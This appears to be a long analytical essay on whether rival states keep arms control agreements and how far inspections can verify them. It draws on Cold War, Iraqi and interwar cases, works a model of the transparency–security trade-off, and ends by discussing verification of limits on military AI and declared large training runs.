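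American critics wanted the United States to leave both SALT II and the ABM Treaty. Instead, it negotiated the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union and the two countries began work on START I, a treaty to cut long-range weapons, while the earlier violations were still unresolved. In 1989 Moscow admitted that the radar broke the ABM Treaty and agreed to tear it down. Egel and Vaynman conclude that cheating needn't destroy an agreement or prevent the next one. The ABM Treaty supports this conclusion better than SALT II does, because Reagan announced in 1986 that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II's limits, citing Soviet violations as one reason.

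The ABM Treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States lawfully withdrew after giving six months' notice, to build defenses against smaller states such as North Korea. It had survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and Reagan's plans for missile defense in space. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, quotes George W. Bush's explanation that relations with Russia were now "cooperative rather than adversarial". American leaders gave up the treaty when relations were unusually friendly, partly because they no longer thought they needed it.

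### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. From the mid-1970s they hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker. By the late 1980s the program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The United States accused Moscow of a violation, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.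 Western governments learned the program's scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Annual State Department reports still question Russia's compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

The Soviet Union's breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the sceptics' best case. The Soviet Union had helped to write the treaty, but it broke it on an enormous scale and misled its rivals for years. The case is also strong evidence for the opposing view, because the same Soviet leaders signed missile agreements with the United States that year and mostly kept them. Satellites could count missile silos, but from above a plant that grew anthrax looked much like one that made vaccines. The agreements also differed in what they offered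 the Soviet Union. The missile freeze held back American launchers that Soviet leaders feared, while the germ weapons ban gave them little because Nixon had already renounced those weapons unilaterally in 1969.

The weapons differed in many ways besides visibility, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of visibility. The cheating was also less dangerous than its size suggests, because the United States had judged germ weapons to be of little military use to it and still had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter an attack. A state can accept the risk of a secret violation if the forbidden weapon wouldn't decide who wins a war.

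One violation doesn't always lead other states to cheat. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Syrian government used poison gas in its civil war after joining the treaty against chemical weapons, and other members did not do the same. They also think a state may benefit from staying in a treaty that another state is breaking, if the treaty still gives it information. Russia restricted some flights under the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph each other's territory from the air, but the treaty still gave the United States images of Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014 that it could show to allies without revealing its own intelligence sources. The United States lost that information when the Trump administration left the treaty, citing Russian violations.

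### New START

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and it allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Both countries met the limits by the 2018 deadline, although Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and was by then deploying a missile that the INF Treaty banned. A government can evidently violate one arms agreement while keeping another with the same rival.

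Inspections under New START broke down before its limits did. The United States and Russia stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty. It stopped exchanging data and attending the treaty's consultations but said it would still respect the caps. The United States withheld its own data in response. American officials could no longer confirm that Russia was staying below the warhead limit.

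The New START treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the war in Ukraine and American worries that China's buildup had made the American arsenal too small. Fyodor Lukyanov, a Russian foreign policy analyst, said on the podcast The Trialogue that he believed Russian officials were still willing to discuss keeping the status quo.

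Of these cases, New START most clearly shows hostility itself doing the damage. Lippert cites the political scientist Lionel Fatton, who argues that arms control agreements tend to collapse when relations worsen. Russia's offer to keep a cap shows that the two countries still had a common interest in one, but the war made Russia unwilling to admit American inspectors while the United States was arming Ukraine. China's buildup would have caused a separate problem even if Washington and Moscow had been on good terms, because a cap that matches American and Russian arsenals no longer suits the United States once it also has to deter China.

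### What studies of compliance have found

All of these cases involve Washington and Moscow, so they may be better evidence about those two governments than about hostile states in general. Larger studies cover a wider range of cases, but few directly measure compliance with arms limits.

James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) examined how states treated their enemies in twentieth-century wars, on subjects including poison gas, the bombing of cities and the treatment of prisoners. One side's conduct closely followed the other's. The link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty, which suggests that a treaty helps enemies match each other's restraint by settling what counts as a breach. Compliance was better on gas, which generals control, than on prisoners, whom any soldier can mistreat without orders. Democracies were more likely to obey a treaty if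 they had ratified it, while ratification made little difference to other governments' conduct. This gives some support to Trachtenberg's complaint that democracies keep rules their rivals ignore.

Reciprocity works well on a battlefield because the victims of a gas attack know at once what has happened, whereas a secret weapons program can go unnoticed. Morrow's result therefore fits agreements on how armies use a weapon better than agreements on what they may build, and it can't show that a state would detect a forbidden AI training run in time.

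Even a high rate of compliance may be weak evidence that treaties change what states do. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaties, that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means, and that punishment is seldom useful. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply so often because most treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. They defined a treaty's "depth" as how much it changes what states do.

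Suppose a government plans to build 1,000 missiles. If a treaty caps it at 1,000, it will comply without changing its plans. A cap of 900 would make it give up 100 missiles, and a cap of 300 would make it give up 700. Both sides gain much more from the lowest cap if they keep it, but each also gains more by cheating, so deeper cuts need more enforcement. A researcher who pooled all three caps might find excellent compliance and wrongly conclude that enforcement was unnecessary.

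SALT I was fairly shallow by this measure. It held launchers near the numbers the two sides already had or were building, and it did not limit warheads. The INF Treaty was much deeper, since it abolished a class of missile that both sides had just deployed in Europe, and it came with far more inspection. Downs and his colleagues predict roughly this relationship between depth and inspection. The INF Treaty also answers part of Gray's charge that successful arms control is unimportant, because the Soviet Union gave up 654 modern SS-20 missiles that it would probably otherwise have kept.

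In the newest study of a region's whole record, Lippert assessed 37 agreements since 1918 that limited conventional forces in Europe, either by capping what a state may own or by demilitarizing an area such as an island or a border. He classes 18 as successes, 10 as failures and 4 as something in between. Events such as a change of alliances made the other five irrelevant. Twelve of the 37 are still in force, and Russia is a party to at least seven.

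Lippert's figures rebut the view that arms control always fails, but they are less encouraging about great powers. Six of the agreements capped the forces of rival great powers: the four interwar naval agreements, the INF Treaty and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. None is a clear success on his scale, and three are failures. Many of the successes are narrower, such as the 1921 convention that keeps the Åland Islands in the Baltic free of fortifications. Nine of the ten failures date from 1919 to 1940, and most of those collapsed as Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union set out to overturn the existing order. Sceptics are right that revisionist governments endanger arms control.

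A related article, *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, compares 22 of the cases to find which combinations of conditions go with success or failure. It suggests that agreements run into trouble when great-power rivals cap their forces across their whole territory, and when they run an agreement entirely themselves instead of delegating some of the work to a separate body. Twenty-two cases are few for testing four conditions, and how far each agreement succeeded is a matter of judgment. But a separate body can at least keep inspecting and reporting while its members quarrel.

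The evidence suggests that monitoring and matching incentives explain compliance better than friendship does. The Soviet Union kept missile limits that satellites could check but violated a ban on biological weapons that nobody could check. The ABM Treaty outlasted the worst years of the Cold War and ended when relations were good. Russia violated the INF Treaty while complaining that countries outside it could have missiles that Russia could not. But monitoring alone didn't save that treaty, and after 2022 hostility ended the monitoring under New START. Compliance doesn't require good relations, but a proxy war can remove the access it depends on.

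### The agreements that are missing

These studies cover only agreements that rivals were willing to sign. Governments that expected to lose by signing, or were certain the other side would cheat, stayed out. If 100 pairs of rivals considered a limit, 30 signed it and 24 of those kept it, the compliance rate would be 80 percent, but readers could infer almost nothing from it about how the other 70 would have behaved. Those 70 would probably include the most hostile pairs and the pairs whose weapons are hardest to monitor.

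Vaynman's comparison with pairs of states that didn't sign shows what makes an agreement more likely, but not whether those pairs would have complied with one. For example, the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers in 1964, but the proposal failed before satellites had made silos easy to count. If the Soviet Union had signed and then cheated, the record of arms control would look worse and the case for monitoring would look stronger.

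According to Vaynman, states demand intrusive monitoring when they suspect a rival most and settle for light reporting when they suspect it least. A simple count could therefore show heavily inspected agreements failing as often as others even if inspections help, just as patients in intensive care die more often than patients at home even though the care helps them.

Agreements without inspectors tend to look better kept than they are, because cheating can go undetected. Until 1979 outsiders had little solid evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, so a study made then would have counted it as compliant. The error is largest for weapons that are easy to hide, and software is among the easiest to hide.

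## Whether states can accept the inspection that distrust demands

In the 1990s the United States knew that the Soviet Union had run an enormous germ weapons program and doubted that Russia had shut all of it down. Routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention could have given inspectors access to Russian laboratories, but the United States opposed them, mainly to keep inspectors away from its own biodefense program, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

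Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. Access that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also reveal information an enemy could exploit. The less a state trusts its rival, the more access it demands, and the more the rival has to fear from granting it. Two governments could both gain from a limit on arms and still fail to agree on one, because neither can safely let the other check. Monitoring replaces trust in a closed deal, where each side's own intelligence is good enough, but distrust becomes an obstacle again when monitoring needs the other side's cooperation.

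### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In 1951 the CIA studied a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to count and check each other's armed forces. It concluded that frequent, unrestricted inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. The analysts expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, about which its spies knew little. They expected the United States to gain more than the Soviet Union from what inspectors notice in passing, such as the state of the economy or the upkeep of equipment, because Soviet society was so closed. They recommended keeping technical data out of the inspections, although this would leave more room for cheating.

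How much inspectors learn depends partly on what is banned. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on making bombs from it. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors could watch them without going anywhere else. But an army could make bombs quickly and on a small scale at any of its bases, and disguise this as work on conventional explosives. Inspectors would therefore have to visit many bases, and would see everything else there.

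Whether a state can accept inspections also depends on how much they would reveal. They reveal much more about a state whose army owns the relevant sites and protects the government from its own people than about one where private companies own the sites and the press already reports on the state's affairs. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fits this pattern. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but the deal did not give them the same access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Easy access to those bases could have given the United States a list of targets.

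### The two requirements of an open deal

In the example of the closed deal, A and B shared a stake worth 20, and A had to detect about half of B's failed attempts to arm. Now suppose that A's own satellites and spies would detect only 20 percent of them. A closed deal is then impossible, and B would have to accept an open deal, which means admitting inspectors.

To meet the transparency requirement, an open deal must let A detect enough to deter B from arming in secret. The formula is the same as for the closed deal, except that τ, the chance of detection, includes detection by inspectors, and A already knows some of B's secrets in any conflict that follows a breach.

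The deal also has to meet a security requirement. Access must be limited enough that A would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack B or outbuild it. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3 gives this condition as

1 + δE − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The new symbol, E, is what A would get from a conflict that began while B was open to inspection. The others have the same meanings and values as in the closed deal: δ is the weight on the next period (0.95), λ the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds (0.1), k the cost of the attempt (0.05), W what B gets once armed (14), and V what B gets if the deal collapses (8).

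The deal can hold only if what A could get by turning on B, plus what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, is no more than what the two have to share. Otherwise, A could not offer B enough to keep it in the deal and still have enough reason to stay in itself. The 1 at the start is the value of the present period, which the two sides divide before either can break the deal.

In the example, expelling the inspectors is worth −0.05 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 8) = 8.12 to B. Adding the present period brings this to 9.12, which leaves 10.88 of the 20. E can therefore be at most 10.88 ÷ 0.95, or about 11.45. A conflict was already worth 11 to A, so the inspections may improve A's prospects by no more than about 0.45.

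Whether that is enough depends on how much the inspectors give away. Suppose that each extra unit of detection adds an amount *a* to A's value in a conflict and takes the same amount from B's. (One unit is the difference between detecting nothing and detecting everything.)

| What access gives away (*a*) | Detection A needs | Most that B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | No limit | Yes |
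| 1 | 0.53 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.43 | No |

When *a* is 1, any level of detection between about 53 and 65 percent supports a deal. When *a* is 2, A needs 58 percent detection but B can safely allow only 43 percent, although a conflict would still do the two of them just as much harm. No deal is possible once *a* passes about 1.3. Leaky inspections also raise the detection A needs. They improve A's prospects in a conflict, so A offers B less for staying in the deal, and B then gains more by arming in secret.

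Distrust can prevent a deal even when inspections leak less information. Suppose *a* is 1, but A's leaders wrongly believe that B would get 16 once armed, when it would actually get 14. They would insist on detecting 78 percent of failed attempts, but B can allow only 65 percent. Better information about B's aims could make this deal possible, but B has to refuse the inspections that might provide that information.

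Gray and Trachtenberg worry about whether the inspected state is honest. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspected state also has reason to worry, because inspections reveal its activities without showing it how the inspecting state will use that information.

### Saddam's palaces

Iraq after the Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its banned weapons programs and accept inspectors from a special commission, UNSCOM. The resolution placed the burden of proof on Iraq and tied the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association.

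Even after 1996, with its weapons programs suspended, Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the security service that protected him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was now protecting himself. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so the inspectors needed to see them, but Saddam lived in them. The security service had also concealed the weapons programs, so the inspectors needed to question its staff.

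Saddam had good reason to be afraid, because the United States was covertly helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured recordings of his meetings, senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Many American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an innocent government would also refuse. Suppose analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq is hiding weapons, and are sure that a guilty Iraq would keep inspectors out of the palaces. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt to 91 percent if an innocent Iraq would refuse only one time in ten, but to only 53 percent if an innocent Iraq, fearing a coup, would refuse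 nine times in ten.

Coe and Vaynman reject the rival explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, saying that the evidence contradicts it. Their own conclusion, that war would not have come without the trade-off, is harder to accept. Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, so American distrust had some basis, and Washington wanted Saddam gone as well as disarmed. His advisers came to think that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. If they were right, even harmless inspections would have offered Iraq little.

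Coe and Vaynman also point out that after the invasion, American-led investigators established at modest cost that the weapons did not exist. This shows thorough inspection was technically possible. But the obstacle had been Saddam's fear for his government, which had fallen by then.

### Britain's empty cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have needed inspectors. They knew that inspection could work because Allied officials had closely supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. Even the French, who wanted to be strict with Germany, admitted that this supervision had let them check German compliance. France insisted on inspections in any new agreement on land or air forces, but Britain would not accept them at home.

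In 1932 Britain's Admiralty told the cabinet that inspectors might discover how far the country's stocks of war material had fallen. Some were dangerously low, and the risk was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The navy's political head called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain wanted to hide the shortage even from France, which it had promised under the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to help defend against a German attack. Ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how little Britain had.

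Britain had so few arms that it could easily have kept to a limit, but inspectors sent to confirm this would have exposed its weakness to any possible enemy. The United States similarly worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about American defenses in the Philippines.

In conference transcripts and the internal discussions of the British cabinet and the American navy, Coe and Vaynman found little sign that the powers had simply tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. The delegates did argue over which weapons were offensive, but each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

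### Three inspections or seven

When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests, they came close to agreeing on inspection in principle but could not agree on the number of inspections. Instruments could detect tremors from far away but could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites.

Moscow, according to SIPRI, saw checks on military activities before any disarmament as close to espionage, while Washington considered a promise to disarm without controls an empty gesture. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which covers the talks of 1961 to 1963, reports that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said three inspections a year would be enough and any more would amount to spying.

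The number of inspections the United States wanted kept changing. Arthur Dean, who led the American negotiating team, explained the figure to William Foster, the head of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). He recalled that the United States had wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections, but American scientists expected many more, so Washington wanted up to 20. Better instruments had since brought the figure down to between eight and ten. By March 1963 it was seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

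Dean also objected that a quota of two or three inspections a year would in practice allow only one, because a team would never want to use up its last visit early in the year.

Officials in Washington disagreed about how many inspections were needed. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, thought six to nine would be satisfactory, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Meeting, July 27*. The following February, Foster told CIA director John McCone that he would accept six, although official policy was still ten. McCone's record of the conversation is in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year and thought American intelligence might explain as many as half of them. Applying Dean's rule of inspecting one in five to the remaining 20 or 25 would give four or five inspections, close to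 Khrushchev's three.

The table uses simple arithmetic to show the difference between three and seven inspections. It assumes that inspectors choose sites at random, that a visit to the site of a real test always exposes it, and that American intelligence never wrongly dismisses a real test. Two rows use six tests, a figure from McCone's memo, which says that American weapons scientists needed six or eight more tests to turn a new fusion device into a weapon of limited effectiveness.

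| Soviet tests, and all suspicious tremors that year | Chance of catching at least one test with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test among 22 | 14 percent | 32 percent |
| 6 tests among 22 | 64 percent | 93 percent |
| 6 tests among 45 | 36 percent | 66 percent |

An official who feared a single secret test would find both quotas inadequate. An official who cared only about a series of tests, and trusted American intelligence to rule out half the earthquakes, might think a 64 percent chance of exposure was enough to deter Moscow. Foster's staff took roughly this view of the proposed system. They thought the Soviet Union could probably get away with one or a few small tests, but that the United States would discover any meaningful series. McCone was not satisfied, because the treaty would stop American weapons from improving without guaranteeing that Soviet work would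 stop too.

A misunderstanding also hurt the talks. In late 1962 Dean spoke to Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, who apparently came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the "offer", but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and Washington refused to go below its own figure.

On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would permit no inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The two sides immediately turned to a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which neither needed inspectors to verify. They signed it three weeks later, and both continued testing underground.

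Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this, since the two countries limited only what each could check alone. But Khrushchev had other reasons to sign. Harriman thought he wanted to isolate China, which would not join, by getting as many countries as possible to sign. A treaty without inspections served that purpose just as well, so Khrushchev's reversal doesn't prove that three inspections had become too dangerous.

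### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has studied these disputes since her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990). According to the summary of her later work in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, because instruments have known limits and cheating has drawbacks. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Seismologists, for example, could not have calculated that seven was the right number of inspections.

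Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In the debate over a complete test ban, both sides had the science partly right. Opponents made the most generous assumptions about how easily a cheater could muffle a test, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity and how much a country would lose if caught.

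American governments have also changed the standard. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* records that the Reagan administration replaced the "adequate" verification of the 1970s with a stricter test, "effective" verification, which put more weight on on-site inspection. The administration then judged that SALT II and a 1974 limit on the size of nuclear tests fell short. The Baker–Nitze test requires less than certainty. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, it requires a government to be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Whether a violation is significant is again a matter of judgment, and it depends on the country's other defenses.

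Demands for inspection are not always sincere. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that the United States itself would have found too dangerous, because they expected Soviet leaders to refuse and take the blame. In 1962 Kennedy considered going along with a British plan that allowed fewer inspections than his own, partly because he was fairly sure that Moscow would reject it. An outsider can't tell whether a state that demands more access fears cheating or wants the talks to fail.

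Daley worries that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and increases the state's fear. He expects limits on AI training to suffer badly from this cycle. More evidence might not end it, because governments, like individuals, tend to use new evidence to support what they already believe, as SIPRI observes.

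### Ways to make inspection safer

Negotiators can sometimes make inspection acceptable by limiting what it reveals. In the talks on the INF Treaty, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access. It settled for much narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but would not help the United States win a war. Inspection can therefore be less dangerous than the people responsible for secrets claim.

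Improving a state's own intelligence also helps, because it leaves less for inspectors to do. In the worked example with *a* at 2, no deal was possible when A could detect 20 percent of failed attempts alone. If better satellites raised that to 35 percent, any level of detection between about 54 and 58 percent would support a deal. But Daley points out that tools for catching cheating can also extract more secrets from whatever a state discloses. If they pushed *a* above about 2.3, a deal would again be impossible.

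An independent body could inspect both sides and report only whether each was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but each state has to believe that the body is impartial and that its rival has no agents inside it. The CIA infiltrated UNSCOM, which was meant to be independent.

States could also ban more than they need to, so that there are fewer permitted activities to tell apart from banned ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Each could then have checked the ban from outside, without worrying about which factories were secretly preparing to build tanks, but their economies would have had to do without cars and trucks.

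None of these measures settles how much doubt is acceptable. To settle that, Daley recommends that rivals test inspection methods together before either has a treaty position to defend, so that opponents can't reopen every technical question when agreement is near. He also wants them to test what information each method leaks and to let the inspected state audit what inspectors collect and keep. The Group of Scientific Experts did this kind of early joint testing for nuclear tests. It developed and tried out detection methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the work took two decades.

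## Whether compliance with limits on military AI can be observed

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies weapons technologies by two properties that affect how they can be monitored. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Technologies that are hard to distinguish need closer monitoring. Close monitoring is more dangerous when a technology is highly integrated, because inspectors will see many things besides the banned weapon.

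A military version of a technology is easier to distinguish from a civilian one when it differs in size or shape, comes from different factories, or operates from different places. It also helps if converting the civilian version takes a long time, since that gives others a chance to notice. Integration is higher when a technology does many jobs and costs little to adopt for another one.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the tests to 24 technologies. Some changed over the years, so there are 29 cases in all. The table gives examples.

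| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear bomb fuel | Biotechnology since 1953, cyberweapons, drones |

States have reached limits most easily on technologies in the top left. For those in the top right, they relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go. They accepted intrusive inspections for nuclear fuel because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but also saw an advantage in proving that they weren't building a bomb. States reached almost no agreements in the five cases in the bottom right, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

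### Missiles, biotechnology and AI

Fixed missiles now pass both tests, but they once failed the first. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so when the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections in the talks that followed. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this change. Vaynman and Volpe add that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, and that missiles and space rockets had since become easier to tell apart.

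Biotechnology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a germ weapon. Many industries also depend on the technology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement covering a technology with both problems, and it has no inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fail both tests too. The signs of a military purpose would lie inside the software. Many weapons and products will use AI, so showing it to inspectors could expose many of them. They call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". But AI was not one of their 24 technologies, so their forecast is based on five other cases. Those cases are also ambiguous, since governments sometimes reject limits on a weapon simply because they want it.

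The forecast treats AI as a single technology, although data centers are much easier to see than software. Daley places a data center that trains leading models somewhere between a missile silo and a fermenter. Its thousands of chips and heavy power use make it visible, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and weapons programs at the same time.

Lamberth and Scharre offer a second way to compare possible limits, by whether states want them (desirability) and whether states could make them work (feasibility). Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "horribleness", meaning the suffering, indiscriminate harm or instability it causes. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can obey it and check each other's compliance, and how many countries have to join.

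A limit can fail even when everyone can see what happens. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. An army whose autonomous weapons misidentify targets could also break a limit by accident.

### Human control of nuclear launch

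A rule that people must control nuclear launch is highly desirable but almost impossible to check. Lamberth and Scharre think an adversary probably could not observe what AI does in another country's nuclear command system. An inspector in a command post could see officers at their consoles, read the procedures and watch an exercise, but she could not tell how much a recommendation on a screen had influenced an officer's decision, and her hosts could change the software after she left. No nuclear power is likely to let a rival in anyway, since knowing how launch orders travel would help an enemy block them.

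The pledges that American and Chinese leaders have made also leave open where human control begins. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an American military program that uses AI to gather, organize and analyze information so that commanders can decide faster. The program's aims include adding nuclear command and communications. A president could then make the final decision personally while relying on warnings and options that AI had selected. The United States could say it had kept its pledge, and a Chinese inspector would have no instrument for measuring how much control the president really had.

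A limit that nobody can check may still hold if nobody wants to break it, which is probably the case here for now. But an automatic response could start to look useful to a government that came to fear a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. Its rivals could learn of the change only from spies or from the government itself.

### Limits on autonomy in weapons

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons each missile gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no equivalent measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that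 all AI experts would accept.

Autonomy in a weapon is hard to see. A drone's cameras and other sensors are visible, but the program that acts on their data is not. The same drone could need an operator's approval for every strike one day and choose its own targets the next.

Lamberth and Scharre point out that even if inspectors examined the software, an army could update it after they left, far faster than it could build another missile. If inspectors came every six months, a state that needed two years to produce a forbidden missile would have to hide the work through about four visits. But if a software change took a day, each visit would show only what the weapons were running that day.

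Lamberth and Scharre suggest two ways to close this gap. Devices on the weapons could alert inspectors whenever the software changed, but an ordinary update on the eve of a war might then look like a violation and worsen the crisis. Alternatively, manufacturers could put the approved code into hardware that nobody can rewrite, but an army would then have to replace parts whenever it wanted to correct a fault or respond to a new enemy tactic.

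States could instead limit something they can see. If they feared swarms of autonomous drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software controls them. In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union were worried about nuclear warheads, but they banned all ground-launched missiles within certain ranges, including those with conventional warheads, because that was easier to verify. Such broad bans are less attractive to states because armies have to give up much more. Small armed drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, so few governments would accept a ban on them now.

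Rules about behavior need no inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states agree on how unmanned ships should act near other vessels and signal that they are about to use force. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend managing behavior when a technology lies in the dead zone. They acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

### Declaring large training runs

Large training runs leave much more evidence. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing power used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. For a time, an American executive order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

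A rule of this kind covers every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so no one has to tell military AI from civilian AI. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, it makes the activity easier to distinguish but leaves it highly integrated. In the cases they record, limits on technologies of that type, such as warships and aircraft, came with carefully restricted inspection. However, the rule does not govern which models go into weapons.

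In Daley's example, the United States and China would agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. The agreement would only give each side warning, without capping anything. A joint body would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if the two didn't match.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and that the state has not left any out, at either known or hidden data centers. The paper covers only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so smaller users would keep their privacy.

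*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that companies document every transfer of chips along the supply chain, and that inspectors, cameras and staff interviews confirm what the factories produce. If the records showed 100,000 chips delivered to a country that had declared 97,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 3,000, which might be broken, in storage or in an undeclared data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares advanced chips to nuclear material, since both are countable, expensive and made by a few suppliers. The comparison no longer holds once training ends, because a trained model is a file that can be copied by anyone who obtains it.

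**On-site visits.** AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre, proposes routine visits to the largest facilities, with further inspections triggered automatically by unusual computing activity. The automatic trigger is meant to avoid a problem with older treaties, under which a government had to accuse another before inspectors could make a special visit. Governments have held back when the suspect was backed by a great power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and proposes monitoring declared data centers continuously. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to switch off the chips, and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

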